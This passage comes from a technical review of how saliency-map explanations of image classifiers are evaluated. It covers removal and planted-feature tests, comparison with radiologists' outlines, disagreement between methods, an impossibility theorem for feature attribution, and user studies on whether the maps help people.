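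The best method depended on the colour that replaced the removed pixels. With the most important pixels removed first, gradient times input did best with the average colour, and SHAP did best with random colours. The order of removal changed the ranking even more. With the least important pixels removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input did worst. An edge detector doesn't use the classifier, so its success shows that this metric can give good scores to maps that don't reflect the classifier. The edge detector marks large areas of one colour as unimportant, and painting over such areas removes little that any classifier needs.

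Tomsett and colleagues also examined whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when the order is always the same and about 0 when it varies at random. Researchers often consider a metric unreliable if its α is below 0.65. The highest value was 0.48, partly because the edge detector consistently came last. Without it, the highest value was 0.37, and the single-pixel metric reached no more than 0.09. Some of this variation could be genuine, because different methods may suit different images. Whatever the cause, the method with the best average score may not produce the best map for a particular image.

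The single-pixel metric hardly agreed with the others. Its correlation with the test that removes the most important pixels first ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. The study covers only one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present it only as an illustration that such metrics can be unreliable.

A breast MRI study shows that the problem persists with modern networks. Poolpol and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that sorts scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They used 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing. They compared four ways of removing a patch: filling it with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan, and attention masking, which stops the transformer from using the patch at all. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for four of the methods and a random ranking. Gradient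 Attention Rollout adds gradients to attention rollout, Grad-SAM weights attention by gradients, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

| Ranking of patches | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
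| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method appears to do about as well as chance, and HiResCAM, which was designed to be more faithful than Grad-CAM, appears slightly worse. With attention masking, all four are clearly better than chance. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that the black patches, which were far darker than anything in the scans, disrupted the network's predictions so much that it hardly mattered which patches were missing. A test using only black patches would therefore have led researchers to conclude that none of the maps was useful.

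Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout score better than the other methods in every column, but which of the two scores better depends on the fill and on how much of the curve is counted. Over the first 30% of patches, Gradient Attention Rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117, while Grad-CAM did better on insertion, with 0.637 against 0.621. The confidence intervals overlap in all of these comparisons, so the study does not show that either method is better.

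The comparison between families of methods depends more on whether the maps are specific to a class. Grad-CAM's maps are and attention rollout's are not, which gives Grad-CAM an advantage when the test measures the score of one class. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, falling behind attention rollout's 0.413. The class-specific comparison is the relevant one for a user who wants to know why the network answered "malignant".

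The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the ranking may differ for a more accurate classifier. But a map should reflect a mediocre network as faithfully as a good one, so the low accuracy is no reason to dismiss the disagreement between tests.

Removal and randomisation tests can also give conflicting results for the same method. In *qZACH-ViT*, RISE and a version of Gradient Attention Rollout did well in removal tests, yet the cosine similarity between their maps before and after randomisation was close to 1. The paper therefore treats their good removal scores with caution, although cosine similarity exaggerates the resemblance between smooth maps.

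### Planting a feature that the classifier must use

A test with a known answer avoids many of these disputes. Zhou and colleagues build one for images the same way as for the beer reviews, by assigning random labels and adding a feature that predicts them.

The researchers collected 1,200 photographs of each of several easily confused bird species. For each experiment, they took two species and labelled each photograph "positive" or "negative" by tossing a coin. They then altered part of every positive photograph by adding a watermark, blurring it, adding noise or changing its brightness or hue. Without this artefact, a classifier would be right only half the time on average. With 200 test images, the chance of getting 95% right by luck is negligible.

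Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, they measured the share of attribution that fell on the region where the artefact could appear:

Attr% = Σ |s_i| over the region / Σ |s_i| over the whole image

where s_i is the attribution of pixel i. A faithful map should have a share close to 100%. A map with random values would have a share about equal to the region's size, so if the region covered 40% of the image, the share would be about 40%.

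None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image, which is about halfway between a random map (40%) and a perfect one (100%). Results also varied with the type of artefact, which a developer looking for an unknown artefact would not know.

The test includes the negative photographs, which have no artefact. The classifier's prediction for these should depend on the watermark being missing, so a correct map should mark the place where it would have been. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence. One likely reason is that LIME and similar methods can hide a watermark but cannot easily create one. A viewer who looks only at maps of negative predictions might therefore never learn about the watermark.

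Further experiments varied one factor at a time. As a network's accuracy rose during training, its reliance on the artefact had to rise too, but attribution to the artefact clearly increased only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also attributed more to watermarks with larger letters, although the network relied on small and large watermarks alike. This weakness matters because people need most help with artefacts they would not notice themselves.

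Zhou and colleagues also made the labels depend partly on the birds, by keeping each original label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. If r is 0.8, the bird alone allows at most 80% accuracy. Using Shapley values, they calculate that for a perfect classifier the artefact should get a share of at least 1.5 − r, or 70% in this case. With SHAP, the watermark's share declined as expected when r increased. With the gradient, it did so only for photographs that contained the watermark. For other artefacts they saw no such trend, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

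Assigning new labels is essential to the design. In an earlier test by other researchers, each class of animal had its own type of background, and the correct map was supposed to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images was also accurate on images showing only the animals, so it was unclear which part the network had used.

These tests are the most convincing because the right answer is known, but they used only artificial artefacts, such as a watermark or a blurred corner, each in a limited region. A method may do better or worse on other features, such as a dog's face or a subtle texture. Zhou and colleagues suggest that before interpreting a real model, developers should train a similar one that has to use a known feature and check whether their saliency method finds it.

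### Agreement with human annotations

The most common test in medicine compares a map with an expert's outline of the disease. A standard measure is intersection over union, the area that the map and the outline share divided by the area that either covers. If the map marks 40 cells, the expert marks 60, and 20 cells are marked by both, the result is 20 / (40 + 60 − 20) = 0.25. The pointing game described earlier is less strict, because only the map's highest point has to lie inside the outline.

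Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, used both measures to compare seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines. Other radiologists also drew outlines, to show how closely human experts agree. Grad-CAM generally located diseases better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM did better when the classifier was more confident, and fell furthest behind the radiologists on diseases that were small or had complicated shapes. Its maps have only a few dozen independent cells, so one would expect them to do poorly on such shapes even if the classifier had used exactly the right part of the image.

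These results matter to a hospital that wants to use maps to show doctors where a disease is, because a map that misses a small nodule is unsuitable for that purpose whatever the reason. But a low score does not show whether the map is faithful to the classifier. The map may misrepresent a classifier that used the nodule, or it may correctly show that the classifier used something else, such as a label in the corner of the X-ray.

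A high score is also ambiguous, because diseased tissue often differs visibly from its surroundings and a map that merely follows contrast can overlap with the outline. In the breast MRI study, most of the class-specific maps located the lesion in malignant scans, but the methods differed considerably in the deletion test. This suggests that maps that find the lesion can still differ in how faithfully they reflect the classifier.

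An outline can be used to test faithfulness if there is separate evidence that the classifier relies on the outlined area, as in the planted-feature experiments. Some researchers instead supplement outlines with other checks. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) combines localisation scores with a version of the weight test that randomises ten layers. This combination can expose a map that highlights the object without depending on the network, but it cannot show that a map that depends on the network highlights the right pixels.

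## Why do saliency methods disagree, and can any be relied on in general?

Two saliency methods can produce very different maps of the same decision, even if the software computes both correctly. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things about the classifier, so a map that is reliable for one purpose can be misleading when used for another. There is also a proof that some popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than guessing at a common task, predicting how the score would change if a given part of the image changed a little.

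### How much methods disagree, and how people choose

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Twenty-four thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

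Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

If two lists of five features share three, the agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank or the same sign.

One study compared explanations of ResNet-18's predictions on 1,449 photographs. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

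Both results partly reflect how the comparison worked. LIME and Kernel SHAP hid the same regions, which came from existing object outlines, and a photograph usually contains only a few such regions. The pixel comparison was much stricter because it ranked every pixel. Two maps can highlight the same dog and still correlate weakly if they order thousands of background pixels differently.

The pattern was clearer in a table of criminal defendants with seven features each. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree. The first pair measures rates of change, while the second estimates contributions to the score. We would expect this pattern if the methods disagreed because they measure different things, rather than because of calculation errors.

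Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two differed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP most often (66.7% of the time) and gradient times input least often (7.0%). They cited a method's theory or more recent publication in 33% of cases, a better match with their intuition in 32%, and the custom of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data in 23%. A method's theory is relevant to its faithfulness, but the other reasons are weak evidence of how the model reached its prediction. Fourteen participants said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

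*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree about it, with the developer controlling how much disagreement remains. But methods that agree can still share a fault, such as an unsuitable baseline. Training also changes the model, so this approach doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

### Either feature, or both

Two very small networks illustrate how correct methods can disagree. Each has two features, a and b, which are 1 if present and 0 if absent:

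OR = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

AND = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The first network outputs 1 if at least one feature is present, and the second only if both are. If the features were two weathervanes, the OR network would answer "flagpole" when it detected either one, while the AND network would need both. In a photograph with both weathervanes, each network outputs 1. With a baseline of 0, each weathervane gets these attributions:

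| Method | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in score when this feature is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient is 0 for OR because the score is saturated. In the Shapley calculation, the first feature added gets the full credit of 1 for OR, and the second gets it for AND. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 0.5 in both cases. Integrated Gradients fades both features in together. The OR score rises during the first half and the AND score during the second, so each feature's average gradient is again 0.5.

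None of these numbers is a mistake. Removal gives zeros in the OR network, as occlusion usually does when evidence appears twice. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients credit both weathervanes, but they assign the same values in both networks, so their maps don't show whether covering one weathervane would leave the score unchanged or reduce it to 0.

A score for the pair of features does separate the networks. The interaction between a and b is

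f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

which is −1 for OR and +1 for AND. A negative value means that the features can substitute for each other, and a positive one that they need each other. However, an image with 50 superpixels has 1,225 pairs, and a heatmap has no room for them.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested 14 methods on tasks of this kind. They trained small convolutional networks and transformers on short lists of numbers whose labels followed from AND, OR and XOR gates (XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true). The lists also contained inputs that had no effect on the label. The main results cover only networks that classified every test case correctly. They counted an error when a map ranked an input needed for the answer below an irrelevant one. The table shows error rates for six of the methods, averaged over the 21 datasets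 with equal weight for each class.

| Method | Cases with a needed input ranked too low | Relevant inputs ranked too low |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26.4% | 21.5% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| DeepLIFT | 32.2% | 26.1% |
| Kernel SHAP | 45.2% | 35.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 46.5% | 38.9% |
| Attention | 48.1% | 42.6% |

No method was reliable in every scenario, and all did poorly on XOR. Many methods did worse when several inputs were necessary together than when one of several was enough. Grad-CAM instead did worse with inputs that could replace each other. This fits the OR example, since Grad-CAM's weights come from gradients, which vanish when the score is at its maximum. Guided Grad-CAM came second here even though it had failed the weight-randomisation test, which again shows how much a method's rank depends on the test.

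The error rates probably do not carry over to photographs. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that XOR is rare in images, because a dog's presence does not rule out a cat's. The lists also lack the spatial layout that Grad-CAM relies on. Irrelevant inputs may even shift the score of a perfectly accurate network slightly, and a faithful map should then give them some importance. Still, the methods often failed to pick out the inputs that determined the answer, even though the tasks were far simpler than recognising a barn.

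Schwenke and Atzmueller averaged each method's attributions into lookup tables and used these to predict the network's answers. For all 14 methods, a table of scores for pairs of inputs predicted the answers more accurately than one for single inputs. Accuracy rose from 51% to 67% for Kernel SHAP and from 67% to 75% for Grad-CAM. The best result was 76%, for attention, so even the tables for pairs left out a good deal.

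### Why a husky, and compared with what?

A map for "husky" also does not specify what the husky is being compared with. Elisha and colleagues distinguish pointwise questions, such as "Why husky?", from contrastive ones, such as "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" They also distinguish questions about a single class from questions about a group of classes, such as "Why dog?"

Suppose a classifier bases its raw scores for the two breeds on a snout s and blue eyes e:

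S_husky = 3s + 2e

S_shih-tzu = 3s

If both features are present (s = e = 1), the snout contributes 3 to the husky score and the eyes contribute 2, so a map for "Why husky?" peaks at the snout. The husky score minus the shih-tzu score is 2e, so a map for "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" marks only the eyes. For "Why dog?", we could average the two scores, which gives 3 for the snout and 1 for the eyes. A viewer who takes the first map as an answer to the second question will wrongly conclude that the snout distinguishes a husky from a shih-tzu.

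The choice between raw scores and probabilities can settle this question without the user noticing. If these are the only two classes, the gradient of the husky probability is

∇P_husky = P_husky · P_shih-tzu · ∇(S_husky − S_shih-tzu)

A gradient map of the probability is therefore already contrastive, while a gradient map of the raw score is pointwise. With 1,000 classes, the contrast is between the husky and all the other classes at once, with the most probable rivals weighted most heavily.

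Elisha and colleagues adapted existing methods to each type of question. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with the most important, and measured the effect on the relevant classes. For "Why A and not B?", for example, they blacked out the pixels that a map marked as favouring B and measured A's lead over B. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where higher is better. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) extends Integrated Gradients to the network's inner layers.

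| Method | Why sports car and not convertible? | Why sports car and not other cars? | Why car? | Why car and not truck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, so these results give little reason to switch methods when the question changes, as long as the user changes the score that the method explains. Elisha and colleagues infer from the higher values in the last two columns that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but this comparison is doubtful because the columns measure different quantities. IIA's lead needs independent confirmation, because some researchers developed both IIA and these measures. IIA came third on an older contrastive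 measure, which Elisha and colleagues interpret as a weakness of that measure.

### When the map changes and the prediction does not

Even with a fixed method and question, the map can depend on details that don't affect the prediction. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input data without affecting the model, and many methods then gave misleading attributions.

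The two-pixel classifier S = 10a + 2b, with a = 0.1 and b = 1, shows how this can happen. Suppose the software stores every brightness with 1 added, and the classifier subtracts it again:

S = 10(a′ − 1) + 2(b′ − 1)

The stored values are now 1.1 and 2, but the score is still 3 and the gradients are still 10 and 2. Gradient times input now gives 11 and 4 instead of 1 and 2, so it ranks the first pixel above the second. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 also gives 11 and 4, because a stored value of 0 no longer represents black. Moving the baseline to 1 restores the original attributions.

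Kindermans and colleagues propose that a method should respond to such a transformation only as much as the model does, a requirement they call input invariance. With Integrated Gradients, a user can avoid the problem in this example by defining the baseline as a picture, such as a black image, rather than as the number 0, but gradient times input has no baseline to set.

Small changes to a photograph can also alter its map. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) reports that two similar inputs with the same predicted label can get very different explanations. For 1,000 small photographs, it compared the direction of change that alters the explanation fastest with the one that alters the class score fastest. The two were roughly at right angles, so a change can affect the map a lot and the prediction only a little. The paper attributes this fragility to the network itself and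 does not conclude that explanations are meaningless. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so a map is weaker evidence when it comes from someone with an interest in what it shows.

An unstable map isn't always a bad one, because the network's behaviour may really change between two similar images. A common measure of instability ignores this. It takes the largest value of

‖map(x) − map(x̃)‖ / ‖x − x̃‖

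over images x̃ close to x. Consider a network with one input and the output ReLU(x). Between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, its gradient jumps from 0 to 1, which gives an instability of 1/0.2 = 5. A useless method that always returns 1 has an instability of 0.

Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, therefore judge stability relative to the network. They treat each map as a set of weights that predicts the score near its image, then check whether the maps of two similar images predict the same score halfway between them. In the example, the halfway point is x = 0, where the gradient predicts a score of 0 from either side. The method that always returns 1 predicts 0.1 from the left and 0 from the right, so it does worse than the gradient by this measure.

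One study tested a new measure of saliency map stability on nine methods, using 50 photographs with small changes chosen to lower the class score. One of the methods, Fake-CAM, returns the same map for every image. On the usual measure, where lower is more stable, Fake-CAM scored a perfect 0 and Integrated Gradients scored 9.0. On the new measure, Integrated Gradients was the most stable at 0.24, and Fake-CAM was the least stable at 3.18. However, the new measure assumes that attributions work as local weights, which suits gradient methods better than methods such as Grad-CAM, whose values have a different meaning.

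### The impossibility theorem

Users often want to know what would happen if part of the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone can infer this from an attribution. For Integrated Gradients, SHAP and similar methods, they prove that such an inference can be no better than a random guess. The proof rests on four conditions:

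- The method is complete. If there are several baselines, their average score takes the place of the single baseline score.
- The method is linear. If the model simply adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The feature can take values on both sides of its current one, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
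- The models under consideration are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The intuition is easiest to see with a single pixel. Let its brightness be 0.8 and the baseline 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution as f(0.8) − f(0), whatever the score does in between or beyond. Here are four possible models:

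| How the score changes as brightness x increases | f(0) | f(0.8) | Attribution | Effect of slightly more brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily as 0.5x | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Score rises |
| Rises to 0.6 at x = 0.6, then falls | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Score falls |
| Rises to 0.4 at x = 0.4, then stays flat | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No effect |
| Falls from 0.4 to 0.2 at x = 0.4, then rises | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Score rises |

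Three of the models have the same attribution but respond differently to extra brightness. The steady model and the one whose output falls first behave identically near 0.8 but have different attributions. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some model in the class has both.

Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution whether the score would rise or fall. For any decision rule, take its lowest rate of correct answers over all the models that rise, and do the same for the models that fall. The theorem limits the sum of these rates:

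lowest rate for rising models + lowest rate for falling models ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rise" achieves 1 + 0. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all, so a zero attribution doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that some eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of survival.

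The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models, and training might rarely produce those worst-case models. Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that the problem is wider. They prove that the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the models in one family of very simple, single-input models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular datasets, but every method was close to random on the three image datasets.

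The image result is less damaging than it sounds because each feature tested was a single pixel. A small change to one pixel usually has almost no effect on the score, and people read saliency maps by region. The theorem also covers groups of features, but the experiments do not show how often attributions mislead people about a region of a photograph.

### What the theorem leaves open

The attributions are still correct by their own definitions. Integrated Gradients, for example, divides the difference in score between a photograph and a black image according to its own rule. The error comes from using this division to predict the effect of a small change. For very small changes, the plain gradient is the right tool. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect whether the score responds to a feature if the range of changes is small enough. It can fail for larger changes, as in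 the OR network, where both gradients are 0 but removing both features lowers the score from 1 to 0.

The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear, so it does not apply to methods such as Grad-CAM, RISE and learned masks. These may still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues note that several masking methods do better than Integrated Gradients and SHAP on many tasks, but that no one has established mathematically when they work.

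Bilodeau and colleagues report that Fokkema and colleagues proved a different limit in 2022. Methods whose attributions vary continuously with the input can fail to show users which way to change a feature near the boundary between two classes. The correct direction may switch abruptly there, so requiring stable maps can conflict with getting correct answers.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that carry nearly the same information. Two equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so a ranking of features that is faithful to each model has to change between them. A ranking that must put every pair of features in order therefore can't be both faithful and stable across models. This matters less when explaining one fixed network. Someone who wants a conclusion that survives retraining could let the ranking report such features as tied.

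Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the model about it directly. To find out whether a score responds to a pixel, a user can try n random values of the pixel within the range of interest and see whether the score ever changes by more than ε. If the range has width δ and the score never changes faster than L times the change in the pixel, this test gives no false alarms and detects a real response with a probability of at least

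1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can vary independently, and reaches about 20,000 for ten pixels, such as a tiny watermark. A developer who only needs to know what happens when the whole watermark fades can vary its opacity instead, and because opacity is a single number, a few queries may be enough.

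## Do saliency maps help people understand or check a classifier?

Even a faithful map is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. User studies test this by giving people a task and measuring how well they do it with and without maps. Maps have helped people work out which part of an image a classifier relies on. They have rarely helped people tell the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones or classify images more accurately themselves, and they can make people more willing to accept its mistakes.

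Most studies use one of three tasks:

- Prediction: the participant says what label the classifier will give an image.
- Verification: the participant sees the classifier's label and says whether it is right.
- Assisted classification: the participant decides what the image shows, with the classifier's label and map as advice.

For the barn that ResNet-50 labelled "flagpole", the correct responses would be "flagpole", "no" and "barn". A person can succeed at one task and fail at another; for example, someone who recognises the barn may still be unable to predict that the classifier will get it wrong.

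### Benefits, null effects and costs

The broadest evidence comes from Müller's review of 68 user studies, 47 of which compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these 47, 55.3% found some benefit, 70.2% some null effect and 29.8% some negative effect.

The percentages add up to 155.3% because one study can have several outcomes. For example, a study counts in all three categories if maps improve participants' accuracy when the classifier is wrong, make no difference when it is right, and slow everyone down. We therefore can't subtract the percentage for harms from the percentage for benefits to get a net effect, or conclude that maps help in just over half of cases.

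Müller warns against reading too much into these percentages, because they show how many studies found an effect, not how strong or consistent it was. A study that found a large positive effect overall and a negative effect in one condition counts equally towards both. The quality of the evidence also varies, since only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of participants' performance.

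She therefore compares the studies by what participants had to do. Maps helped more often when the task directed attention to the classifier rather than the image. The evidence was most consistent for detecting a classifier's biases. Maps also helped participants identify the areas that had affected a prediction, which a map shows directly.

### Predicting what the classifier will answer

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 participants with a technical background to predict the output of a VGG16 network that detects objects in everyday photographs. Participants predicted whether the network would report a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others.

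For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's results. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported it in three where it was absent. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples. Nobody saw a map of the photograph itself, so the maps could help only by teaching something that applied to new images.

Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). The difference amounts to less than one extra correct answer over 14 photographs. The network was right on six of the 14, so someone who always expected it to fail would have scored 57.1%. Participants expected it to be right 67.3% of the time. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its successes, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses.

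The maps had a much clearer effect on what participants noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. In the group with maps, 83.9% of the features named had a definite location, such as an animal's legs or outline, compared with 54.6% in the group without. Participants with maps also mentioned the background and colour less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may distract people from general properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the result but can't be marked on a map. They also found that when the network missed an animal, the map usually highlighted very little, so participants had hardly any clue why.

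In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment with 1,150 participants. About 240 passed the attention checks and other filters for each of three classification problems. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, a map of each image. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. Leaving the maps out of the test prevents a method from doing well simply because its maps give away the answer.

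The experiment measured the usefulness of a method after K training images as

Utility-K = accuracy of participants trained with maps / accuracy of participants trained without maps

The overall Utility score combines the three rounds. A score of 1 means that the maps made no difference, and 1.2 means that participants predicted 20% more answers correctly. The three problems tested different kinds of understanding:

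- Husky or wolf: the network relied on the background, and its answer was wrong for half the images, so knowing the animals was not enough.
- Leaves: the network distinguished two plant families whose leaves non-experts cannot easily tell apart by shape. Participants had to learn which finer details mattered, such as the veins.
- Foxes: the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would do so.

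The table shows the Utility scores. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over training without maps. The last row is for a control map that highlights conspicuous parts of the image without using the network.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
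| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82% on huskies and wolves, but it was the least useful method for foxes. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for huskies and wolves but among the most useful for leaves. Grad-CAM's maps may be detailed enough to show that a network uses the snow, but too coarse to show which leaf veins it uses.

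No method helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows where the important features are, but not what they are. If the map highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their width, their shape or something else. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more similar. However, the study includes only three problems, which differ in many other ways, so the correlation is weak evidence for this cause.

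The studies that Müller reviewed support the general pattern, since maps consistently failed to help people understand why a classifier confused two similar classes. In her terms, a map's usefulness depends on whether "what" follows directly from "where". If a classifier uses the snow behind a wolf, marking the snow nearly explains the mistake. But if it confuses two kinds of fox, marking the head doesn't show the viewer what about the head caused the confusion.

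### Judging whether the classifier is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested how well 320 lay participants could check a classifier's labels. Each participant saw a series of photographs with ResNet-34's label and its confidence in that label, and decided whether the label was correct. Some participants saw only this information, while others also saw one type of explanation.

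One group saw saliency maps made with Grad-CAM, and another saw maps made with extremal perturbation, which searches for a smooth mask of fixed area. A third group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training images from the class that ResNet-34 had predicted. Roughly half the participants judged images from all of ImageNet, and the rest judged only images of dogs, whose breeds most people find hard to distinguish. The table shows the average percentage of correct judgements.

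| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM left accuracy almost unchanged, and people with training images did significantly better than people with Grad-CAM. A photograph of a bee-eater that ResNet-34 labelled "lorikeet" shows why. The training images showed lorikeets' distinctive blue and orange pattern, which the bee-eater lacked. A heatmap often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong, so it doesn't reveal this kind of difference.

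On dog images, participants shown extremal perturbation maps or training images did significantly worse than those shown only the label and confidence. Those shown Grad-CAM maps did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant. The harm was clearest for adversarial images, which Nguyen and colleagues had altered slightly so that the network would misclassify them. Explanations tended to make participants accept the wrong breed. The maps marked a broad part of the dog's body, and the training images often showed a breed that a layperson could hardly tell from the correct one.

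The averages in the table overstate how often a classifier fails in ordinary use, because two-thirds of the images had wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy on unaltered images, weighting each kind by how often it occurs in the dataset. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepts every label above a certain confidence. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw the classifier's confidence were right 84.8% of the time. People who also saw a heatmap did better, with accuracy of up to 88.8%.

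People shown any of the three kinds of heatmap beat the automatic rule by about 6 to 8 percentage points, even when the heatmap didn't depend on the classifier. Some of the gain may therefore come from drawing attention to the object, not from information about the classifier's decision. On dogs, the automatic rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people with heatmaps did worse. Only the group with training images did slightly better, at 82.9%.

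*HIVE* (2021), short for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations, reports similar problems in studies with nearly 1,000 participants. The studies covered Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations: BagNet, which classifies an image from small patches, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of the image with learned prototypes. The explanations encouraged trust even in wrong predictions. Explanations for right and wrong predictions also looked too similar to help participants tell which predictions were right.

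In one *HIVE* task, participants saw four possible classes, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. The classes had neutral names such as "class 1", so participants had to rely on the explanations. According to Müller, they did better than chance with saliency maps. This is a weak test, because people who can read the labels on everyday objects may do much better without any map. Colin and colleagues also object to simplifying some of the explanations, because complexity is part of what makes an explanation hard to use.

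### Classifying the image with help

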